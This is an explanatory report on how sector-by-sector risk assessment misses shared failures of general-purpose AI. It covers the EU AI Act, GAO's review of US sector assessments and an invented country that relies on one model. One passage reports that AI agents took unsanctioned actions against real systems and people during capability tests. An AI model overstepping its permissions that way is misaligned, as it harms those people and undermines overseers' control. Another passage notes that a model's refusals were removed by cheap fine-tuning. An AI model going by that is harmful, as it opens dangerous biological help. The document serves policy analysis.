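# Assessing the risks of general-purpose AI across sectors and anticipating cascading effects

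## Risk assessment, sectors and general-purpose AI

Risk assessment means finding out what could cause harm, whom it would affect, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Governments mostly do this one sector at a time, with banking supervisors assessing banks, health inspectorates assessing hospitals and energy regulators assessing the grid. General-purpose AI fits this division badly because banks, hospitals and electricity companies can all use products built on the same model, for tasks its developer did not fix in advance. Problems in one sector can then spread to the others. If every sector assessed its own risks well, what would the assessments together still miss?

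### The parts of a risk assessment

A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a flood, a software fault or a person intent on fraud. *Disaster risk* (2017), an entry in the standard terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines risk as potential loss over a set period, as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. Exposure covers the people and property within the hazard's reach. Vulnerability covers whatever makes them easier to harm. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, UNDRR's introductory guide, includes social and economic conditions here as well as physical ones. Capacity means the strengths and resources people have for coping.

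If a hospital's doctors use an AI product to summarise patient records and it sometimes leaves out an allergy, the omission is the hazard. Exposure is the number of patients whose doctors work from the summaries. Vulnerability depends largely on staffing and habit, because a doctor who opens the full record before prescribing will catch most omissions, while one on a busy night shift may not. Capacity includes the pharmacist who checks prescriptions and the ward's ability to treat a reaction.

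From these the assessor estimates a likelihood and a severity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines risk as the combination of the two, and *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it in nearly the same words. Neither specifies how to combine them. The usual shortcut is to multiply them, but the product doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A one-in-ten yearly chance of losing €1 million and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing €100 million both come to €100,000 a year, but a hospital with €20 million in reserve would survive the smaller loss and not the larger one. It therefore makes sense to report likelihood and severity alongside their product.

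In UNDRR's *Disaster risk assessment* (2017), the assessor identifies hazards, reviews their technical characteristics (location, intensity, frequency, probability), analyses exposure and vulnerability, and then judges whether existing ways of coping would be effective in the likely scenarios. Someone must also decide whether the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after protective measures, is acceptable.

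Two of those steps are hard to apply to AI. Assessors can tell whom a flood exposes from its location, but a model sold over the internet has no such location, so exposure depends on who has bought which product. Assessors also usually estimate frequencies from past records, and a model released last month has almost none.

### Why assessments follow sectors

A sector assessment is a risk assessment that covers one part of the economy or one kind of infrastructure. The agency responsible for that sector usually carries it out. This makes sense because the work requires specialist knowledge, such as the clinical knowledge to judge how serious a missed allergy could be, or the engineering knowledge to judge whether a wrong switching instruction could black out a city. The health inspectorate can also demand incident records from hospitals and order them to change their practice, which a general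 AI office often cannot do. And the public knows which agency is accountable when something goes wrong.

Governments have built institutions on this pattern. An account from the National Academies, the US advisory bodies for science and engineering, describes a federal directive that gave each infrastructure sector a committee, paired with a government agency, to study that sector's problems. The US now counts sixteen such sectors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that the EU's general rules on AI also apply alongside laws on particular products.

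Infrastructure researchers have long been familiar with this drawback. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, argue that managing and regulating sectors in isolation makes it harder to understand how they depend on each other. The same gap exists among individual operators. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) observes that operators typically assess risk for their own organisation and may be unaware of threats from other infrastructure, or uninterested in them. A study across sectors still needs these assessments as inputs, because only the operator knows what it relies on and how long it could manage without it.

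### What a general-purpose AI model is

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The legal definition in the EU AI Act likewise requires that the model show significant generality across distinct tasks and that others be able to integrate it into a variety of downstream systems. A narrow model, by contrast, does one thing, such as ranking search results or playing chess.

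Developers make such a model in stages. They collect and clean a very large body of text, images or other data, and then train the model on it. Training adjusts the model's "weights", which are the strengths of the connections inside its neural network. Further training on smaller, selected material makes the model more useful and, ideally, safer. A hospital still could not use the resulting model by itself. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. In their example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

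The distinction matters to an assessor because tests of a model and tests of a system can give different results. A vendor's filter may catch a fault in the model, or the vendor's instructions may create a fault that the model alone does not have. *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also notes that general-purpose systems may become part of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, in which case the high-risk rules apply as well.

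### One model in an invented country

Imagine a small country with one large bank, one main hospital and one electricity operator. A developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. The developer has no data centres, so it runs the model on a cloud host's machines. A software vendor pays for access and builds an office assistant around the model, adding its own instructions, document search and filters. It sells the assistant to all three organisations.

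| Organisation | What it does with the model | What else it relies on | Who assesses its risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains it and sells access | Cloud host | Itself |
| Cloud host | Runs it | Electricity | Itself |
| Software vendor | Builds the assistant | Developer, cloud host | Itself |
| Bank | Sorts suspicious payments for staff to release or block | Vendor, electricity | Banking supervisor |
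| Hospital | Summarises records and drafts discharge letters | Vendor, electricity, bank | Health inspectorate |
| Electricity operator | Plans repairs and drafts switching instructions for engineers to approve | Vendor, bank | Energy regulator |

When a nurse asks for a summary, the request goes from the hospital to the vendor's software, which adds the patient's record and a set of instructions and sends everything to the model on the cloud host's machines. The summary comes back the same way. A fault can arise at any point. The developer may release a new version of the model, the vendor may change its instructions, the host's data centre may fail, or the nurse may mistake a draft for a finished document. A downstream effect is harm that arises after the developer releases the model, through the products, users and institutions that rely on it.

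In Lewis and Petit's terms, the vendor is upstream and the hospital downstream. The hospital has a first-order dependency on the vendor, which serves it directly, and a second-order dependency on the cloud host, with which it may have no contract. There is also a loop, because the host needs electricity and the electricity operator plans its repairs with a product that runs on the host.

The right-hand column of the table shows three agencies at work and three companies that no sector agency looks at. Even the developer of a real model would struggle to fill in the rest of the table. According to Bengio and colleagues, use across many sectors makes it hard for developers and regulators to know the full range of a model's applications, and so to test for them before release.

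### Cascading effects and common-cause failures

A cascading effect occurs when harm in one system causes harm in another that depends on it. A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail together because they share a component or flaw, without any of them bringing down the others. Infrastructure researchers commonly follow the classification in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which also includes the escalating failure, in which one disruption makes a separate one worse or longer.

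In 2004, a flood at a major telecommunications centre in Rome caused failures that cascaded into other sectors. According to Stergiopoulos and colleagues, a pipe that fed the centre's cooling plant broke, and the water knocked out circuits and the main power supply. This disrupted organisations that had not been flooded themselves. Fiumicino airport had to close check-in, ticketing and baggage services, banks and post offices ran late, and the local power distributor, ACEA, lost remote monitoring and control of its network.

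CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, gives a collapsed bridge as an example of a common-cause failure. The collapse closes the road, blocks the ships below, and breaks the gas, power and telephone lines that the bridge carried. These disruptions all result from the collapse rather than from one another.

Real events tend to mix cascading and common-cause failures. In Rome, the same water cut the main power supply, stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. This was a common-cause failure inside the building where the cascade began. The label also depends on which two systems are compared. The failure cascaded from the telecommunications centre to the airport, but the airport and the banks failed from a common cause, and neither harmed the other. An assessor who leaves out the telecommunications centre will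 see only the common-cause relation.

The difference matters because it affects which remedy works. In the invented country, a wrong switching instruction might cut power to a district, so that the hospital switches to generators and the bank closes branches. A good backup power supply limits this kind of cascade. If instead a new version of the model misreads dates, the bank might block legitimate payments, the hospital might send patients the wrong appointments and repair crews might turn up on the wrong day, all in the same week and with every machine running normally. In this case, a backup system helps only if it does not use the same model.

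### Three meanings of systemic risk

Systemic risk is generally the risk that a whole system, and not only one of its parts, stops working properly. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces how the term's meaning has shifted over its long history in finance. The regulation behind the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors financial stability, refers to a disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott (2003) wrote of breakdowns in an entire system as opposed to its components. Steven Schwarcz (2008) emphasized the mechanism, in which an event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. If one software flaw stopped every bank on the same morning, Kaufman and Scott's definition would easily cover it, but Schwarcz's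 would fit less well because the banks would fail at once rather than in succession.

Complexity science, which studies systems whose parts interact in ways that are hard to predict, defines systemic risk without reference to money. Dirk Helbing defines it as the risk that failures in a network are not statistically independent, because some components fail as a result of others failing. Ortwin Renn and colleagues add that the effects spill over from the system where they began into other systems. A sector assessment has the most trouble with this spillover because it covers only one sector.

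The EU AI Act gives "systemic risk" a narrower, legal meaning, which Hacker and colleagues break into three elements. The risk must be significant for public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products built on it; and it must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They interpret the last element as requiring the risk to be markedly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.

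Hacker and colleagues think this is a mistake. In the invented country, the misread dates would do just as much damage to the bank, the hospital and the grid if the vendor's assistant ran on a cheap, two-year-old model. The risk would be systemic in the general sense but probably not in the Act's, because newer models are no more prone to the error. They accept that a legislator may want to put the heaviest duties on a few developers, to spare small firms or to have a clear line to enforce, but they object that the Act builds this choice into the definition of the risk.

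Bengio and colleagues use the plural, "systemic risks", in yet another sense, to mean changes in behaviour, organisations and society that follow from wide use of AI, such as effects on employment. Two documents on systemic risk can therefore have almost nothing in common.

### What a complete set can leave out

Suppose each of the three agencies correctly finds that the assistant will be unavailable to its organisation on 1% of days. If the outages were independent, all three organisations would lose the assistant on the same day one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If every outage came from the cloud host, they would all lose it on the same day one day in a hundred, or three or four times a year. The three sector reports would be identical in both cases, so readers couldn't tell from them whether the outages were independent or had a common cause.

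Severity has the same problem. The hospital's contingency plan may assume that the power is on and that the hospital can pay for emergency supplies. The operator's plan may assume that the bank can pay the repair contractors. Each assumption is reasonable on its own. Lewis and Petit argue that in a power cut, generators, stored fuel and priority for refuelling are not enough without regional coordination and an agreed order for restoring services.

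There can also be gaps between agencies' responsibilities. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes how, during the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, failures in natural gas production spread to gas-fired power stations, then to the wider electricity system, the water supply and the petrochemical industry. People died, and no single operator was responsible for all these systems.

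How much this adds to the risks that sector assessments already catch is partly an empirical question, and some evidence supports relying on those assessments. Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite failure statistics in which large cascades were more frequent than expected but rarely affected infrastructure four or five steps down the chain. If that pattern holds, a regulator who made each operator check its direct suppliers, and perhaps their suppliers, would see most of the important risks. However, the statistics come from media reports, which probably miss less visible failures. They also describe failures that spread along a chain, whereas a flaw in a shared model can affect a bank, a hospital and a control room directly.

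## Choosing what to assess: a sector, a use, a model or a shared dependency

An assessor has to decide what to assess before estimating likelihood or severity. In the invented country, there are at least four options. The health inspectorate could assess the hospital as a whole, including its AI, or only one use of AI, such as summarising patient records. A national AI office could assess the developer's model before anyone has built a product on it. Or somebody could assess the dependency shared by the bank, the hospital and the electricity operator, which consists of the vendor's assistant and the model and cloud host it runs on. Each choice leads the assessor to different evidence and different people.

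### A set of tools and not a sector

Most participants in the debate over what to assess accept that AI isn't a sector in the way that banking or energy is. A sector has its own firms, customers, specialist knowledge and usually its own regulator, whereas AI is more like a set of tools that firms in every sector use. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife and point out that no single body of rules governs knives. Airports keep them out of aircraft cabins, hospitals count the scalpels after an operation, youth camps set age limits, and the criminal law deals with stabbings. Each rule fits a particular setting, and few would make sense anywhere else.

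They distinguish three kinds of variety. Design heterogeneity means that developers build AI with different architectures and training data. Use heterogeneity means that people use it for different purposes, either because there are many specialised tools or because one tool does many things. Problem heterogeneity means that these uses cause different kinds of harm. In one of their examples, a restaurant uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, which carries little risk. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergens, a wrong answer could kill a customer. Inspecting the model alone would not reveal this difference in risk.

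The comparison with knives fails in one important respect, because a developer can change a hosted model for every customer on the same day, while damage to one knife doesn't affect the others. The premise therefore supports both leaving risks to the people who know each use and monitoring whatever those uses have in common. Coglianese and Crum do describe AI as a knife that can reshape its own blade, but they use this to explain why detailed rules go out of date, and they don't discuss simultaneous failure.

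Chatham House, the British policy institute, notes that policymakers commonly compare AI to electricity. It objects that the comparison credits AI with boundless potential, when AI works well for some tasks and fails at others. The comparison also discourages limits on use, because few people want to restrict something as essential as electricity. One national strategy even proposed requiring AI-based solutions in publicly funded strategic investments. Part of the critique is outdated, because it describes AI as imitating only narrow facets of human intelligence, and general-purpose models have since gone well beyond that. But success at one task is still weak evidence of success at another, so a hospital can't judge from a model's exam results how reliably the model reads patient charts.

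Electricity is also a poor guide to how AI fails. Everyone affected by a power cut notices it at once, but a model can keep answering while some of its answers are wrong, and the errors can differ between users. An assessor who planned only for outages would miss those errors.

### How general-purpose AI differs from task-specific AI

Regulators had years of experience with AI before general-purpose models arrived, mostly with systems that score borrowers, rank job applicants or screen tenants. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that many regulatory methods still assume a system with one task. They set out four differences between task-specific and general-purpose AI, in purpose, testing, law and the supply chain.

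Surprisingly, it was easier to write cross-sector rules for task-specific AI than it is for general-purpose AI. Task-specific systems mostly help people make decisions about other people. Whether the user is a landlord or a bank, the main concerns are discrimination, missing explanations and a lack of accountability, so legislators could write one set of rules for many sectors. General-purpose models have no such common purpose. A law firm that drafts contracts with one worries about invented citations and client confidentiality, while a software company worries about security flaws in the code. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are a poor guide to any of those harms.

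General-purpose models are also harder to test. To test a credit-scoring system, evaluators hold back some past loans from the training data, ask the system to predict which borrowers repaid, and compare its predictions with what happened. The test has an obvious target, covers the sort of case the system will handle, and can be repeated by other evaluators. Evaluators of a general-purpose model instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, usually with sets of questions, and hope that the results indicate how the model will perform in real work. Wang and colleagues think the link between test results and real performance is often weak. One reason is that a company's added instructions and training can change a model's behaviour considerably.

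General-purpose AI also raises legal questions that narrow systems mostly did not, including copyright in model outputs, defamation by fabricated statements, fraud with cloned voices and help with making weapons. One team is unlikely to assess all of these well, because copyright lawyers and biosecurity specialists work with different doctrines and accept different levels of risk.

Finally, the supply chain is longer. The developer of a hiring tool often works directly with the employer, but the developer of a general-purpose model may never hear of the hospital. Other companies in between train the model further or build it into products, which makes it difficult to separate the parts and say which one caused a harm. At the top of the chain, a few suppliers provide the models, data and computing power that everyone else relies on. This is slightly at odds with Wang and colleagues' conclusion,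 because reliance on a few suppliers isn't a property of any particular use.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally aim rules at uses and consequences. Rules aimed at models would be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" because they could refer only to what all the uses share. Companies can also get around technical criteria. For instance, EU law on genetically modified crops targets plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops have similar commercial traits and possibly equal or greater risks. Wang and colleagues would accept rules about the technology itself only if rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits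 outweigh the harms. Biological weapons are one of their main examples, because it would be too late for a regulator to react after an attack.

This is convincing for harms that arise within a single use. It is less convincing for a flaw that many uses share, such as the misread dates in the invented country, because each use could have passed a careful assessment beforehand.

Wang and colleagues ask regulators to extend the assessment of a use to the whole "risk chain", the steps from an intention to the resulting harm. The regulator lists the obstacles at each step, identifies which existing rules depend on those obstacles, and checks whether AI removes them. If a model supplied knowledge an attacker lacked, laws that control dangerous biological materials would probably remain largely effective, but a policy of withholding that knowledge would not. A banking supervisor could apply the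 same method to a bank that recognises customers by voice, since that check is only useful while voices are hard to copy. The method can reveal hazards that a sector had never connected with AI, but it follows only one kind of harm at a time.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more trust in existing institutions. They point out that most high-risk sectors have strict rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI. They also think the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can detect suspicious patterns.

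A sepsis prediction tool sold by Epic, an American health software company, is a good argument for local assessment. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was relying partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. If a tool with a single, well-defined purpose can fail this way, a hospital has even more reason to check a general-purpose model on its own patients.

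Narayanan and Kapoor's position has two limits. First, it depends on AI spreading slowly enough in consequential work for agencies to keep up, and they call the rate of adoption a key thing to track. Second, a sector agency can count the critical organisations that use the same model only within its own sector. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit the same vulnerability in all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They use this point to argue against policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies, but it is just as good a reason to count those organisations across all sectors.

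Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, want governments to regulate the technology itself, including its research and development, which is what they mean by "systemic". They give four reasons:

- Some risks come with the technology wherever people use it.
- Passing a separate law for each risk would be slow and would leave gaps.
- Developers cannot make sure that people use a model as intended, especially once copies are in circulation.
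- New harms will appear that no existing rule covers.

They favour approval before release, and would keep rules for particular applications alongside it.

Recent incidents support part of this case. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Because these events occurred in tests rather than commercial use, an assessment of a sector or a listed use would not have covered them.

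However, the experiment that opens Arbel and colleagues' article suggests problems with approving models as well as with regulating uses. Researchers at MIT took a Meta model that refused to help a user acquire the 1918 influenza virus, and removed its safeguards with about $200 of further training. Policing every use of a model that people can download therefore looks hopeless, but a regulator who had approved the original model because it refused such requests would have learned little about the altered one. Some of the risks that Arbel and colleagues call inherent also depend on how a model is used. Sorting people on the basis of historical data can discriminate, but that problem doesn't arise when an engineer uses the same model to find a bug. An approving agency would still face the testing problem, because it would have to decide what counts as a pass for uses that nobody has thought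 of yet.

Coglianese and Crum favour management-based regulation. The law would require each firm to write a plan for finding and controlling risks, carry it out and keep it up to date, and government or independent auditors would check both the plan and the practice. They reach this view by ruling out the alternatives. To write detailed rules for building models, regulators would have to foresee how people will use them. Performance standards work when a model has one measurable function, such as checking legal citations, but not when its function changes. Under disclosure rules, firms have an incentive to do well on the published tests without reducing the real problems. Liability applies only after the harm, and a court must then work out which of several companies caused it.

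This uses what firms know about their own products, but it also misses the risks they overlook. The vendor has good reason to prevent failures that would drive customers away. It would not pay for all the damage if a district lost power, and it may not know which other services the hospital needs at the same time. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms' efforts may slacken without attentive regulators. The auditing they rely on is also scarce. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in the jurisdictions they studied. Ninety allow or require self-assessment, thirty allow an independent third party, and only six are in binding law.

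### Two units in one law: the EU AI Act

Legislators can use more than one unit of assessment. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by how risky its uses were, and the Council and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the resulting law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

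A use can count as high-risk if the AI is part of a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, or if the use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Companies that supply AI for these uses must manage its risks, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible.

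In the invented country, the list probably does not cover the bank's sorting of suspicious payments, because its entry on credit scoring excludes the detection of financial fraud. It also does not mention summaries of patient records or discharge letters, although software with a medical purpose may count as a medical device. The electricity operator's use comes closest, because the list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but lawyers could argue over whether a draft instruction that an engineer must approve is a safety component. The law might therefore treat one of the three organisations' uses, or none, as high-risk. That may be reasonable for each use alone, but a list of uses does not cover an error that they share.

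Narayanan and Kapoor object to such lists for a different reason, arguing that risk may vary far more within a domain than between domains. An insurer, for example, might use AI to decide claims or merely to turn scanned forms into text. The Act partly allows for this by exempting a listed use when the AI performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk.

The Act places extra duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk" in its narrow legal sense. It presumes that a model has the necessary high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand machines, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in less than twelve days. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of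 word fragments in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments would therefore take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is slightly above the threshold.

A developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold. Developers of models above it must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these requirements.

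Wang and colleagues object that computing thresholds miss harmful systems that need little computation and catch harmless ones such as climate models. The EU threshold doesn't catch climate models, because it covers only general-purpose models. But it can still miss harmful systems, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computation.

The Act comes closest to assessing a shared dependency in its criteria for designating a model. One criterion is the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This threshold is a useful warning sign, but it counts every business user equally, whether it is a florist, a hospital or a power company.

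The two halves of the law are at different stages in December 2026. In June the European Parliament adopted the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The main dates are as follows:

| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties to disclose that people are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
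| Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products with their own safety law | Postponed to August 2028 |

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the eight areas and their obligations are unchanged. For the next year, the AI Office can enforce the rules on models, but the duties for listed uses are not yet binding. A hospital that buys a listed product in the meantime can't assume that the supplier has done the risk management the Act will later require, so it has to ask for it in the contract. Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk rules excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly bought time. But *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE, notes that the amendments also extend the restrictions on harmful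 uses to cover non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Responsibility can also move down the supply chain. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation takes on the duties of a provider if it repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. Emergency triage is on the list of high-risk uses, so the hospital would have these duties, once they apply, if it began to rank emergency patients with its office assistant. A hospital therefore needs to track what its staff do with the assistant as well as what it bought the assistant for.

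### How many jurisdictions require a systemic risk assessment

Outside the EU, a legal duty of this kind is rare. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions that matter in AI but have no frontier developer. The twenty include the EU but not the United States or China. Schwab and colleagues use "systemic risk assessment" more broadly than the AI Act does, to cover any duty to assess risks from general-purpose AI at the level of a system, a sector or society, if the harm could be very serious.

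Sixteen of the twenty have at least one provision of this kind, but only the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia have one in binding law. Brazil's binding rules concern AI in the courts and synthetic material in election campaigns, and Australia's apply to suppliers of internet services. Only the EU and South Korea impose binding duties on AI providers across the economy. The South Korean provisions are especially relevant to risks between sectors because they name critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability.

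Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require the assessor to share its findings with a named authority, so even the results of a mandatory assessment may not reach one. If the developer in the invented country kept its findings to itself, the three sector agencies would each have to repeat its work. Only two provisions concern the structure of the market, and both come from the UK's competition authority, which has committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies.

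The study also offers some support for relying on sector agencies. Four in five of the public bodies it maps had their mandates before general-purpose AI appeared, and some of them can already influence AI suppliers through the firms they supervise. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance that licensed financial institutions should have outside specialists review their AI providers' cybersecurity every year. A new AI office might take years to gain similar influence.

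These figures describe texts as they stood on 30 July 2026, not what anyone does in practice. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, and they acknowledge that this helps explain why the EU covers them so fully.

### Comparing the four units

Each starting point would reveal something different about the misread dates. The health inspectorate would find patients arriving on the wrong day and could judge how much harm the delays did. Someone assessing the use of AI for appointment letters might discover that the vendor's instructions made the error more likely. The developer could reproduce the error in a test and correct it for everyone. But only someone who knew that the bank, the hospital and the electricity operator all relied on the same model could have warned that they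 would have problems at the same time.

An assessor with limited time would do well to start with the uses in each sector, since these determine how bad a failure would be, and then group the important uses by the model and suppliers they depend on. The second step adds little if the first was careless, because a list of shared suppliers doesn't show which failures would be easy to tolerate.

| Unit | What it reveals | What it hides | Who can do it |
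|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | How serious a failure would be, given local staff, backups and habits | Simultaneous failures in other sectors, and suppliers outside the agency's remit | The sector agency, with records from operators |
| Use | How a particular task goes wrong, including through the vendor's instructions or users' mistakes | Uses that nobody has listed, and flaws common to unrelated uses | The vendor and the organisation using the product, with checks by a regulator |
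| Model | Capabilities and flaws that many products may inherit, and hazards that appear before release | How much harm a flaw does in a given setting, and what vendors add or filter out | The developer, or a public institute with access to the model |
| Shared dependency | Which organisations could fail together, and through which supplier | Whether each could cope with the failure, and errors confined to one use | A body that can collect supplier information from several sectors, with help from developers and cloud hosts |

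## Checking a set of sector assessments for gaps

After agencies assess their own sectors, someone has to read the assessments together and look for what is missing. Some gaps come from poor or rushed work, and more time and better forms would fix them. Others would remain even if every agency did its work perfectly. An American exercise in 2024 started with the sectors and left gaps of both kinds. An Australian survey in 2025 started with threats that cross sectors, which avoids some of these problems but creates others.

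### The American assessments of January 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. It required nine federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in the infrastructure sectors they were responsible for, first within 90 days and then every year. By the end of January 2024 the agencies had submitted 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), one for each of the 16 sectors and a separate one for elections, which are officially part of the government facilities sector.

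The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then read all 17 assessments. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) measures them against six activities that the auditors took from federal guidance on risk assessment and checked with outside specialists. An assessment counted as fully addressing an activity only if it covered every element of that activity.

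| What GAO looked for | Fully met | Not fully met |
|---|---|---|
| A documented method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Actual or potential uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| The level of risk, which combines likelihood and impact | 0 | 17 partly or not at all |
| Measures to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
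| A link between the measures and the risks they address | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The agencies were good at listing risks, but only one assessment estimated how likely its risks were, and none combined likelihood with impact. The assessments also did little to connect risks to remedies. One agency described the risks of using AI to configure and run networks and wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping the networks reliable, but did not name any of them. An official reading such a report could not tell which risk to deal with first, or whether the proposed measures would reduce it.

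GAO's counts measure the assessments' completeness, not their quality. An agency could have met the criterion on likelihood by making up a number. Leaving the number out may even have been more honest, since officials told GAO that there was little historical data on AI in these sectors. But a ranking needs only rough bands, such as "between 1% and 10% in five years", and an agency can get these through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates.

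### What the cross-sector review added

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates this work, compared the 17 assessments. DHS used the results in its April 2024 guidelines for infrastructure owners. According to GAO, the agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which DHS sorted into ten categories, such as forecasting, customer service and physical security. Most sectors had adopted AI for work that was already partly automated and expected to use it for more complex work later. The agencies also agreed that attackers would use AI to improve their existing methods, and listed similar precautions, including human monitoring of automated processes and tests of models and datasets.

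This kind of review is useful because a precaution that works in one sector may work in another. But it compares what the sectors do and reveals little about what they depend on. The table of uses would look the same whether ten sectors used ten unrelated AI models for forecasting or all used the same one. GAO mentions no comparison of models or suppliers in its account of the review.

The three risk categories that CISA gave the agencies had a similar weakness. The categories were attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. They sort risks by how they begin, so a faulty model update would count as a design failure whether it affected one hospital or every hospital and bank in the country.

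DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk*, the guidelines that came out of the review, calls AI risks to infrastructure "highly contextual" and tells owners to take their own circumstances into account. That is sensible advice for a hospital deciding how carefully to check its summaries, but following it won't reveal who else relies on the same model.

### What has happened since

In August 2024, CISA issued a better template with room for cross-sector risks, for percentages or rankings, and for links between precautions and particular uses. GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk, and recommended that DHS quickly correct its guidance and share it with all nine agencies. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025, but the second round of assessments was due before that, at the end of January.

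President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. GAO's status entry for its recommendation, last updated in July 2026, does not show whether any agency submitted a second assessment. According to the entry, a new order issued in March 2025 started a review of federal infrastructure policy, and DHS believes it cannot develop sector assessments until the relevant part of that review is over. The recommendation therefore remains open, and DHS now expects to complete it by 31 March 2027, two years later than planned.

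The government has also dismantled some of the arrangements that such assessments relied on. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that DHS ended the legal framework under which companies and agencies had discussed infrastructure risks in confidence since 2006, and directed federal bodies to pass most of this risk management to the states. Companies own much of the infrastructure, and few will publicly describe their weaknesses or list their suppliers. In the 2024 exercise, 17 of the 18 industry councils that answered GAO's questionnaire said their agency had asked for their views on AI risks. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that DHS plans to replace the disbanded partnership council and set up a centre for sharing information about AI threats across sectors.

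Fifty state assessments could miss a shared fault as easily as sixteen sector assessments, even though state governments may well know their own utilities and hospitals better than Washington does.

A national register might fill the gap. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (June 2026) criticizes many existing policies for being designed for isolated emergencies rather than systemic disruption. It promises a National Risk Register and calls for revising the requirements for risk assessments in infrastructure sectors. It also calls for risk estimates based on "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Since a new AI model has almost no record of failures, officials might disagree about whether a fault shared by several sectors belongs in the register or is too speculative.

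### Gaps that better sector work would close

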